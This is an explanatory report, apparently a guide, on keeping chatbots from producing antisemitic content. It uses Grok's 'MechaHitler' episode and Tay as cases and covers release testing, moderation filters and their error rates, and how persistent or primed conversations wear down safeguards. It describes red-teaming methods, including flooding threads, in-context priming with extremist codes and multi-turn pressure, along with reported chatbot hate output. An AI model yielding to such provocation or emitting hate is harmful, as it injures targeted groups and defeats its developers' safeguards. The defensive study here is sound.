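xAI improvised its first fixes. As the posts multiplied, it deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the public prompt, according to Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*. For a while the bot could reply only with images, and users shared some in which it seemed to be trying to answer them. xAI also announced that it was banning hate speech before Grok posted it, but its short statement didn't explain how the check worked or what it would block. Ringer called response filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids".

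By the time it apologised, xAI had removed the deprecated code and, in its words, "refactored the entire system", meaning it had reorganised the software. It said it had replayed the threads that set off the bad replies, and had added monitoring and new checks before release. It also promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

The new prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It also now told Grok to assume that X users, as well as the media, were biased, which is a sensible defence against hostile threads. The evidence requirement is less useful against antisemitism, because stock claims about Jews in banking or film often start from a true statistic. For example, a count of Jewish studio heads is empirical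 evidence, but it doesn't show that they conspire.

The Forward asked Grok the question about historical figures again on Wednesday morning, and Grok suggested Nelson Mandela, Martin Luther King and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel. This is reassuring only about that question, which was the most notorious of the week and so the one a hurried fix was most likely to cover.

A week after the posts, xAI disclosed a related fault in Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web, found viral jokes about the previous week's posts, and answered "MechaHitler". Neither the deprecated code nor a hostile user was involved. xAI could delete the original posts on X but not the news reports and memes about them, which its newer model treated as information about itself.

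xAI fixed this with another prompt edit, which Willison (2025) quotes. The new lines told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. The company later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording left a gap. A second edit dealt with Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Here xAI admitted the limits of the method, and a note in the prompt said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). A prompt edit was a reasonable stopgap for both faults, since retraining takes much longer. But the line about identity protects only questions about Grok. It wouldn't help if a search about someone else returned an antisemitic meme.

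Lawmakers had mixed success in finding out more. Tom Suozzi, who co-led the House letter, thanked xAI for a thorough response. In the letter led by Senator Jacky Rosen, members of the U.S. Senate and House asked harder questions about procedure, including what tests xAI had run before the May and July updates, whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism, and what had happened to the review checks promised in May. In an exchange her office published later in 2025, Rosen said xAI had answered none of these questions.

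### How to release a change to the instructions

In May, xAI promised to stop unreviewed changes to the prompt. In July, the harmful text came in through a code change, so a reviewer who looked only at the prompt file would not have found it. A developer should therefore review the assembled text, meaning everything the program gives the model before the user's words. The program can save that text for a sample conversation before and after each software change and highlight the differences. On July 7, this comparison would have shown a block of new lines, including one about offending people.

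Someone other than the author should approve every change to the prompt, as is ordinary practice in software. Contributors to Apache Ambari, an open-source tool for managing servers, may not approve their own changes, and they are expected to settle how to undo a significant change before it is approved. This rule applies directly to the changes in February and May, which individuals at xAI made on their own. It would do less about the July 6 edit, which made a change Musk had publicly said he wanted. In such a case, review helps only if the reviewer can refuse the chief executive. At least one reviewer should also know antisemitic tropes and coded language, and should consider how Grok might apply each line in the worst thread it is likely to encounter.

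The next step is a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The developer keeps a collection of hateful threads and runs them under the old and new instructions. The collection should include neutral questions in hostile threads, leading questions about who runs an industry, and conversations in which the chatbot has already said something wrong. It should also include legitimate questions, such as one about the Jewish immigrants who founded Hollywood studios, because a change that prevents hateful replies may also make the chatbot refuse questions it should answer. The test is meant to catch failures like the Hollywood exchange of July 6 and the flood thread.

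Chatbots vary their answers, so a single clean run means little. If a change makes a fraction p of replies hateful, the chance of seeing at least one such reply in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a rate of one in 1,000, the results are:

| Runs | Chance of seeing at least one hateful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Running 300 different threads ten times each is better than running ten threads 300 times, because the failure may depend on a detail that few threads contain. The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the replies recognises the hate in them, including coded language.

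The tests have to cover every version that people use. The British Ministry of Justice's *Testing and Release Process*, a guide to changing software tools, asks staff to test all user groups and all means of access. For Grok this means testing both the bot on X and the private app, with web search on. A test of the private app alone could have missed the posts of July 8, and a test without search would have missed the surname problem. Lim wrote that xAI carries out "extensive evaluations" before any update, but these either weren't run on the July 7 change or didn't catch the problem.

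After testing, the developer should release the new version in stages. For a bot that posts in public, the safest first stage is a hidden run, in which the new version drafts replies to real threads but nobody outside the company sees them. Staff and classifiers check a few thousand drafts before the new version answers perhaps 1% of requests, and later more. The developer should schedule the release for when the people who understand the change are at work. xAI released its update at 11 pm and, by its own account, noticed the bad replies the next morning.

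Live monitoring can catch problems that the tests missed. A trope repeated a hundred times in an hour appears every 36 seconds on average, and a program that counts unusual phrases could have raised an alarm within minutes, even if it could not interpret the phrase. A jump in user reports or filter scores is also a useful signal. xAI relied partly on the public. In its apology, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), it thanked the X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem. User reports are valuable, but they arrive only after the hateful reply is public.

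When an alarm proves genuine, the developer should restore the last version that worked before investigating. xAI said it began investigating immediately on the morning of July 8, but the bot kept writing replies until about 3 pm. If "morning" meant Pacific time, like the other times in xAI's statement, at least three hours passed. A developer should be able to restore the previous assembled text with one command and, if that doesn't help, switch off public replies. The person on duty needs permission to do both without waiting for an executive.

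The company should then remove the hateful posts from public view but keep private copies, each with the full input that produced it, because investigators could only guess at the cause without them. It should also make its statements from an account that the chatbot doesn't use. xAI posted its statements from Grok's account, where the bot had been posting its own explanations, so readers had to work out which posts came from people. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders check the company's explanation, but only if the published copy matches the instructions in use. xAI updated its public collection by hand, and Willison recommended automatic updates whenever a new prompt goes live.

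xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year and allows for smaller evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". For hate speech, any change to the assembled instructions should be such a trigger, even a single sentence.

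## Filtering messages before and after the model

In July 2025, deprecated instructions changed what Grok wrote, but they couldn't have changed a separate program for checking its posts before publication. This independence is the main reason to have a filter as well as a trained model. Whether a filter would have stopped the worst posts would have depended on its type.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

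The simplest filter looks for banned words. A word list works almost instantly, costs next to nothing, and lets anyone see why it blocked a message. It suits the few slurs that a chatbot should never introduce on its own. But it lets through a politely worded claim that Jews control the banks and blocks a historian's question about a Nazi slogan. A developer can add variant spellings to catch banned words with altered letters, but each addition also matches more innocent words.

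A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labelled as hateful or acceptable. It can recognise hostile phrasing that nobody put on a list, and it usually returns a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is not given the policy behind the labels and must infer it from thousands of examples. If the developer later decides to allow summaries of antisemitic articles, someone has to label new examples and train the classifier again.

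The most flexible filters are language models that read a policy along with the message. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy, so a specialist who learns of a new antisemitic code can add it the same day. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a sample policy for one of these filters, in which each category lists violating and allowed content. A category for antisemitic tropes could list "suggests that someone behaved badly because they are Jewish" as violating, and "quotes such a suggestion and explains why it is false" as allowed.

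These models are slower and more expensive than ordinary classifiers, and they aren't always more accurate. OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model. A written policy is most useful when the harm changes quickly, the cases are subtle or the developer has few examples. Antisemitic coded language often meets all three conditions.

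### What current filters read and return

The table compares five filters. Its descriptions of two 2024 filters, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, come from *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of moderation systems.

| Filter | Input | Output | Hate category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Text and images | Flags, and a score from 0 to 1, for 13 categories | Hate based on protected traits, with a separate category for threats |
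| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and the developer's policy | A decision and the reasoning behind it | Whatever the policy defines |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and images | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories | Text that demeans or dehumanises people for protected traits |
| ShieldGemma | Text and a policy | The probability of a violation | Attacks on protected traits, including racial slurs; positive references are allowed |
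| WildGuard | A user's request and a model's reply | Whether the request is harmful, the reply is harmful, and the reply is a refusal | No separate result for hate |

OpenAI built its free moderation model on GPT-4o. The model's hate categories cover only text. According to OpenAI's current guide, an image without accompanying text scores 0 in these categories, so any antisemitic cartoon with no caption would score 0 for hate. OpenAI also warns that scores may change when it upgrades the model, so a threshold chosen before an upgrade may no longer be right afterward.

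OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's performance by category in tests from September 2024. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. The model scored 0.79 for hate and 0.71 for hate with threats, compared with 0.95 for sexual content. These results suggest that hate is harder to recognise than sexual content, presumably because more depends on who is speaking and why.

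OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, could apply several policies to a message at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of messages, the smaller one for 43.6%, and an internal OpenAI version for 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores, because one error makes the whole message count as wrong. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

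Users can include instructions to such a filter in the messages it reads. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, using users' messages designed to make the models break a system instruction. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using these models as chatbots, and the test did not involve classifying messages, but the result is a good reason to test a filter against such instructions before relying on it.

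Developers can rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2025. The longer sample description of hate in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds a ban on perpetuating negative stereotypes. That ban is worth keeping for a developer concerned about antisemitism, because a polite claim about Jewish bankers may perpetuate a stereotype without openly demeaning anyone. The default categories put hate-motivated violence under violent crime and threats under non-violent crime, so a company that counts only messages in the hate category will leave out some of the worst ones.

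The model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reposted by project-free-llama, lists a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 11% for English replies. Across seven other languages, recall averaged 43% and the false-alarm rate 3%. These figures are averages over 13 categories in Meta's own tests, so the results for hate alone may differ. Even so, a company that serves users in German or Hindi can't assume that the English figures apply.

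NVIDIA's guard model has separate categories for hate, harassment, threats and profanity. This suits a deliberately edgy chatbot, because the developer can ignore the profanity result and act on the hate result. NVIDIA also has a "needs caution" category for borderline messages. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with two variants. One treats borderline messages as unsafe, to catch as much as possible, and the other treats them as safe, to avoid blocking too much.

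Newer tools from 2026 aim for speed and adjustable strictness, judging by those that *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) cites. FlexGuard gives a continuous risk score so developers can choose how strict to be, and SingProbe monitors a model while it generates text. COGNIT-Guard works within set limits on delay and false alarms.

### Checking the request, the finished reply or the reply in progress

A filter on the user's message can stop a request for a racist leaflet before the model responds, but not a hateful reply to an innocent question, as in the flood thread. It may also block a question that the model would have answered well. Meta reports that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also led to more refusals overall.

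A filter on the finished reply allows the model to handle a hateful request properly, for example by rebutting its claim. The filter also has more information to use, as when Llama Guard reads the user's message as context for checking a reply. However, chatbots usually show a reply as they write it, and OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the reply is complete. The developer must either make the user wait or risk showing hateful text and then removing it.

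Checking a reply while the model writes it shortens the user's wait but requires more computation. Suppose a model writes a 400-token reply in five seconds and each check takes 0.3 seconds. If the program checks only the finished reply, the user sees nothing for 5.3 seconds. If it checks and releases the text in pieces of 50 tokens, the first words appear after about 0.9 seconds. That takes eight checks, and if each check covers everything written so far, the filter processes 1,800 tokens instead of 400.

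A partial reply is also harder to judge. A paragraph may state an antisemitic claim and refute it two sentences later, but the filter may cut it off before the refutation. Each additional check also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate replies, eight independent checks would stop about 0.8% of them, although in practice the errors would overlap because the checks cover much of the same text.

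| What the filter checks | Main advantage | Main error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Stops plain requests for hate early | Misses hate the user didn't ask for; blocks legitimate questions about hate | Usually short |
| The finished reply | Can catch hate whatever caused it | Blocks quotations and rebuttals | The user waits for the whole reply |
| The reply in progress | Can stop a hateful reply partway through | Judges a claim before the rebuttal arrives | Short, but with many checks |

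OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running its slower internal filter in the background and intervening if it finds something unsafe. That may be a reasonable compromise in a private chat, but it is a poor one for a public bot, because other users can take screenshots before the filter intervenes. Public bots also have little need to avoid the delay. Grok typically took more than two minutes to reply on X, so users would hardly have noticed another five seconds for a careful check.

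A check can also fail to run, as when OpenAI's service returns an error instead of a score. The developer has to decide in advance what happens then. For a public bot, the safe choice is to hold the reply until a check succeeds.

### Why most alarms can be false

A filter can catch most hateful messages (high recall) and block only a small share of legitimate ones (a low false-alarm rate). Because hateful messages are rare, its precision, the share of blocked messages that are hateful, can still be very low.

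Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are hateful. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of them and misses 50. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate replies. Only about 9% of the 10,940 blocked replies are then hateful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter blocks 999 legitimate replies, and the hateful share of blocked replies (its precision) rises to about 49%.

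In general, if p is the share of replies that are hateful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall, so improving from 9% to 49% at the same recall would require a better filter. The table's figures for the higher threshold and the two-stage filter are invented but plausible.

| Filter | Hateful replies caught | Hateful replies missed | Legitimate replies blocked | Precision |
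|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false alarms | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Same filter, higher threshold: 80% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Better filter: 95% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 950 | 50 | 999 | 49% |
| Original filter, then a slower second check | 855 | 145 | 500 | 63% |

The two-stage filter sends the 10,940 blocked replies to a language model with a written policy. The model confirms 90% of the hateful replies and releases 95% of the legitimate ones, and it reads only about 1% of all replies. OpenAI uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm, where a small, fast classifier with high recall selects what a reasoning model reviews. The reasoning model can't catch anything the classifier misses, so the classifier needs a low threshold. Even though this arrangement reduces computing, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some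 of OpenAI's launches.

Precision also depends on how common hateful replies are. If users flood the chatbot with provocation and 10% of its replies become hateful, the original filter's precision rises from 9% to 91% with no change to the filter. A developer can therefore justify a stricter threshold during an attack than on an ordinary day. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set full of hateful messages poorly predicts precision in normal use.

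### Eight models and one definition of antisemitism

Patel and colleagues tested how well language models detect antisemitism when given a definition instead of special training. They used 11,315 English posts from Twitter, now X, about Jews, Israel and antisemitism, written between 2019 and 2023. Human annotators using the IHRA definition had labelled 17% of the posts antisemitic. The researchers tested eight open models from Google, Mistral, Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen, with 8 to 70 billion parameters and dating from July 2024 to March 2025.

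The researchers compared five ways of giving instructions. One simply asked whether a post was antisemitic. Two added the IHRA definition, either alone or with its examples. A fourth also told the model to think step by step. For the fifth, which they call Guided-CoT, they wrote out steps like those a human annotator would follow:

1. Break down the post to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
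3. Decide whether the author promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and examples.
5. Judge whether the author's attitude to Jews is favourable.

They scored the models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. When each model classified every post 30 times and the majority label was used, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.66 under the guided steps, 0.09 higher than with the definition and examples alone. For the smallest Llama model, the guided steps raised F1 by 0.13 over the plain instruction to think step by step.

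The researchers left out one step at a time and found that every model did better with the checks for sarcasm and quotation, awareness-raising, and the author's attitude. The reminder to follow the IHRA definition may have made most models slightly worse. Developers writing a filter policy should therefore spend more effort on questions that separate hostile posts from similar innocent ones than on reproducing a formal definition.

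On an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 posts, Llama 70B reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for antisemitism. Its precision was 0.68 and its recall 0.78, and it wrongly flagged about 8% of the posts that weren't antisemitic. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million messages were antisemitic, it would catch 780 of them and wrongly flag almost 80,000 others. Ordinary chatbot messages would probably cause fewer false alarms, since every post in the test was about a sensitive subject, but the model was clearly not ready to block messages on its own.

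Voting over 30 answers barely helped on that earlier dataset, where a single answer scored 0.72. It also takes a lot of compute. Llama 70B wrote an average of 107 tokens per post with only the definition and 372 with the guided steps, so 30 guided answers would take about 11,000.

Some models often gave no usable answer. Across the five kinds of instruction, Google's Gemma 12B failed to give one on 15% of posts, and tended to reply that a post was "potentially" antisemitic or needed more context. Qwen's QwQ 32B failed on 5%, frequently because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. Llama 8B sometimes refused because it treated the request to classify a post as a request to write one. The guided steps cut its refusals to 0.07%. A filter built on such a model needs a rule for these cases, because treating every non-answer as "safe" would let through posts that were too disturbing or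 unclear for the model to classify.

The models also explained their decisions inconsistently. Patel and colleagues represented the meaning of each explanation as numbers and measured the distance between explanations, from 0 (very similar) to 1 (very different). The guided steps improved accuracy but made the models' explanations less alike. Llama 70B's average distance from the other models rose from 0.11 with the definition and examples to 0.17 with the guided steps, and DeepSeek's model reached 0.27. Some models' explanations for "antisemitic" verdicts were nearly identical for some posts but varied widely for others.

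A large distance means that a moderator can't treat one model's explanation as the standard reason for a verdict, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because this method measures wording and topic as well as reasoning. There is more direct evidence against trusting explanations. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. Wiedemann and Wehrend found that smaller models in particular justified wrong labels with claims that the post didn't support.

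All eight models misclassified the same 260 posts. About 28% of these errors involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes, including most of the false alarms. One false alarm was a post accusing Israel of using its weapons for genocide, which the researchers did not consider antisemitic under the IHRA definition. Another 25% of the errors involved quotation or news, including most of the misses. The models also made errors one would expect from a word list, such as on a misspelling of "likes" that resembles an anti-Jewish slur and on the nickname of the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

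The models may have missed some posts because they saw only the text, while the annotators could also look at linked articles, images and replies. One post counted as a miss said that a French broadcaster had dismissed a Palestinian journalist for exposing Israeli crimes, and nothing in its wording is obviously antisemitic.

### Which kinds of antisemitism a filter recognises

Models have improved since then. Wiedemann and Wehrend tested newer ones on 803 German posts that a specialist had labelled. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 reached an F1 of 0.83 in deciding whether a post was antisemitic. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b, the general model on which the company based its larger safeguard model, scored 0.79 but ran about five times faster, so the researchers used it for their full collection. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of Patel and colleagues, because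 the posts, language and instructions differ.

The researchers also tried giving the models the name of each post's author. This helped most older models distinguish hostile posts from reports about antisemitism, because a Jewish newspaper such as *Jüdische Allgemeine* often describes antisemitic incidents and is very unlikely to endorse them. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The newest models did not benefit, and they seem to recognise reporting and criticism from the text alone.

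Identifying the kind of antisemitism was much harder. The table shows gpt-oss 120b's results for a selection of the 26 categories and, where relevant, how well two people agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Category | Test posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott calls | 17 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Comparison with apartheid | 23 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
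| Secret power and conspiracy | 121 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Accusation of genocide | 61 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Holocaust denial | 13 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Holocaust distortion | 19 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Jews or Israel as evil | 31 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Insults | 13 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Israel as solely to blame for the conflict | 17 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

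The filter did best in categories where posts tend to contain a telling word, such as "boycott" or "apartheid". The competing definitions disagree about several of these categories. A developer who follows the Jerusalem Declaration would have to switch off the category for boycott calls, where the filter is strongest. The filter also handles conspiracy stories about Jewish power fairly well, and all the definitions count those as antisemitic.

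The model's weak results are partly due to the categories. The two annotators hardly agreed on which posts blamed Israel alone for the conflict, so no model could have scored well. They agreed much better on Holocaust distortion, which includes playing down the crime or shifting the guilt, but the model still missed about two-thirds of those posts. This matters for chatbots because a reply can distort the Holocaust in calm, scholarly language.

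A filter can still block a post that the model puts in the wrong category. The model often confused posts portraying Jews as evil with conspiracy stories, but a filter that blocks both categories would stop those posts anyway. Many categories also had so few test posts that a handful of errors could change the score considerably.

Overall accuracy is misleading for such rare categories. The model was 96.8% accurate at identifying posts that put all the blame on Israel, but a program that never flagged anything would have been 97.9% accurate, since only 17 of the 803 posts belonged in the category.

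### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit tested whether moderation systems can tell reclaimed uses of a slur from derogatory ones. It covered 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which are aimed at Black people, gay men and women respectively. None of the slurs was antisemitic. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and a majority considered the use reclaimed in about 59% of cases.

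The researchers tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and four general-purpose models, mostly from 2024. Agreement with the community's judgement, again measured by kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance. It was lowest for the slur against Black people. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. As a group, the moderation systems did no better than the general-purpose models.

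The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, which improved the results for some systems and worsened them for others. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after they told it that reclaimed language was allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from greater leniency toward both kinds of post, which would make some real abuse more likely to get through.

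Some of the audit's conclusions should be treated with caution. WildGuard's makers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. The researchers say that Llama Guard 3 can't be steered by instructions, but according to Meta's guide, developers can rewrite the category descriptions, which might have helped. They also report written reasons from OpenAI's moderation model, whereas OpenAI's guide mentions only flags and scores. The low agreement across so many systems is still convincing evidence that the problem is unsolved, at least for models of that generation.

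Chatbot filters can mistake reclaimed slurs for hate speech, mainly when they screen incoming messages. A gay man who uses a reclaimed slur while asking for relationship advice could have his message blocked before it reaches the model. A sensible developer would let such a message through and check the model's reply instead.

### What filters miss

Filters miss coded hate speech when the words don't look hateful in isolation, as in examples from CyberWell reported by The Jerusalem Post. Commenters who praised Hitler under a news post referred only to half a moustache. Others wrote "promised 3,000 years ago" to mock the Jewish connection to the Land of Israel.

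CyberWell is an advocacy group, and its report gives examples but no miss rate, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The examples do suggest that filters for bots that reply in public threads would work better if they received the thread as well as the reply, because a phrase like Grok's catchphrase about surnames makes sense only to a reader who can see whose surname it refers to.

A filter that examines only text or only images may miss what the two mean together. CyberWell, for example, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with text that celebrated the mass murder of Jews.

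Implicit hate can work through insinuation, without coded language, for example by answering a question about a fraud with a list of Jewish names and no comment. A classifier trained mostly on insults is unlikely to give that list a high score. A model that reads a written policy has a better chance of catching it if the policy describes the pattern, such as mentioning someone's ethnicity where it has no bearing on the question. Training data can help too, and specialists should write examples that are hateful but contain no rude words.

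### What filters wrongly block

Many false alarms happen because a filter reacts to words that often appear in hateful messages. Chance and Chang cite earlier studies that found hate-speech classifiers associate African American English, and even the names of minority groups, with toxicity. Such a filter can wrongly flag the people it should protect, such as Black users who write in that dialect and Jewish users who mention being Jewish.

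OpenAI tried to correct this in an earlier version of its moderation model by training it on about 69,000 artificial examples. The company used sentence patterns that tend to sound hateful, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the gap with a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The model could then learn that the word "black" alone doesn't make a sentence hateful. Average performance on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on the same scale as the scores above. OpenAI says the method reduced the bias only to some degree.

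Quotation and counter-speech are particularly hard to filter correctly because they have to contain the hateful claim. OpenAI acknowledges that even a refusal can trigger its moderation model if it discusses harmful content. A filter might therefore block good rebuttals that a developer has trained the chatbot to give.

An average false-alarm rate can hide how often a filter blocks replies that explain or rebut hateful claims. Suppose that 20,000 of a million legitimate replies do this, and that the filter wrongly blocks 20% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. It then blocks 4,000 explanations and rebuttals, along with 980 other replies. The overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, which looks tolerable, but the filter would block about one in five answers for a teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda.

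The developer can find such conflicts by running the filter on the example replies that trainers have already approved, including the rebuttals, translations and history lessons. Any reply it blocks reveals an error in either the filter or the training. In live use, when the filter flags a reply, the program can have the model rewrite it to attribute the claim more clearly, rather than refuse. The program can then check the new version and send it to a human reviewer if the filter flags it again.

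## Testing and defending against repeated provocation

A user whose hateful request fails can easily try again, and so can thousands of others. Persistence weakens guardrails in at least five ways: through chance, hostile text in the conversation, the model's own earlier replies, sycophancy, and filters that check one message at a time. A defence against one may not work against another.

### Tay, 2016

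On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a good-natured young American woman, on Twitter. Within hours Tay was repeating users' racially charged remarks, and it then began to produce its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)* reports that the chatbot had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended its account.

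Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. It said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. Microsoft had some reason for confidence because about 40 million people in China were using its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, but success with people who enjoy chatting with a bot is a poor guide to how one will respond when a group tries to break it.

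Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice president who wrote the apology, concluded that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design* reports that he also said the company couldn't predict all misuse without learning from mistakes. That is fair for the exact form of an attack, but it was easier to predict that some people on a social network would try one.

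Tay ran on older technology. A current model's parameters normally stay fixed during conversations, so users can't retrain it by talking to it, but they can still fill a conversation with hostile text and repeatedly ask for hateful replies.

### Chance, and chances that grow

The earlier calculation for release tests also applies to a user who repeatedly tries to provoke a hateful reply. If each try has a 0.1% chance of producing one, 1,000 independent tries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to cut the failure rate per try to about one in 100,000. At the 0.1% rate, a bot that posted 96,000 replies would write about 96 hateful ones. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of any chatbot.

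The calculation fits a user who opens a new chat for every try. In a single long chat, the tries aren't independent, because each reply depends on what came before. The next table compares a constant 0.1% chance with one that doubles at every turn, again with invented rates.

| Turn | Constant: chance of a failure so far | Doubling: chance at this turn | Doubling: chance of a failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
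| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 51.2% | 72% |

A test that stopped after one message would give both chatbots the same score, but after ten turns, one has failed in about 1% of conversations and the other in 72%. A developer therefore needs to know whether the chance of failure rises during a conversation, and why.

### Hostile text in the conversation

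Hostile text can draw hostile replies from a chatbot, as Grok's posts of July 2025 showed, but Grok's instructions encouraged such replies. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) looked for the effect without such instructions.

Abram asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. Before the question, the prompt contained five irrelevant examples of an assistant thinking of a number. In one version, the numbers were codes used by extremists, mostly white supremacists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose more dark and authoritarian figures, and in a few of the 100 runs it chose only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted a quarter to half as much in the same direction and never chose only Nazi leaders. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't change.

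Abram attributes this to the smaller model knowing too little about the codes for them to affect it. If so, better models could be more vulnerable to coded language in this respect, but an experiment with three models and one task can't establish that. Lucky numbers also moved Sonnet's guest lists somewhat towards darker figures, so part of the effect came from the odd format rather than the codes. Other researchers found no such effect when they gave GPT-4o up to 256 examples of insecure code. Still, a request that contained no insult and asked for nothing hateful sometimes led to a list of Nazis, and a filter looking for abusive words in the user's message would have missed it.

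Open hostility can have a similar effect. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT messages from real disputes one turn at a time. It increasingly mirrored the hostility and eventually produced insults, profanity and a threat to damage someone's car, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI replied that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which it no longer offers. The study was also about rudeness between two speakers, and a model that swears back at a user may still refuse to demean a religion.

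### The model's own earlier replies

A chatbot's bad replies stay in the conversation, as Grok's did in the flood thread, so a user can get another with very little further prompting.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how much replies worsen when a user persists. They tested open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google with two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the persistent user. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

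| Reply | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

The decline began after the first two or three messages and then slowed, so the failure rate didn't keep doubling as in the invented example. Because most of the decline came early, a test of five or six turns would have revealed the problem, though not its full size.

The simulated user's messages grew milder as the conversations went on. After 15 to 20 exchanges, roughly half or more of them counted as safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the assistant had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions stayed in the context and made further compliance more likely. They caution that a user may still be pursuing the harmful aim indirectly through a message that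 a filter rates as mild.

These effects are large, but the study used only two requests, neither of them about hate, and a single automatic judge that makes many mistakes. The models were also small enough to run locally. The results are a good reason to test chatbots for hate speech over long conversations, but developers shouldn't assume the percentages apply to their own chatbots.

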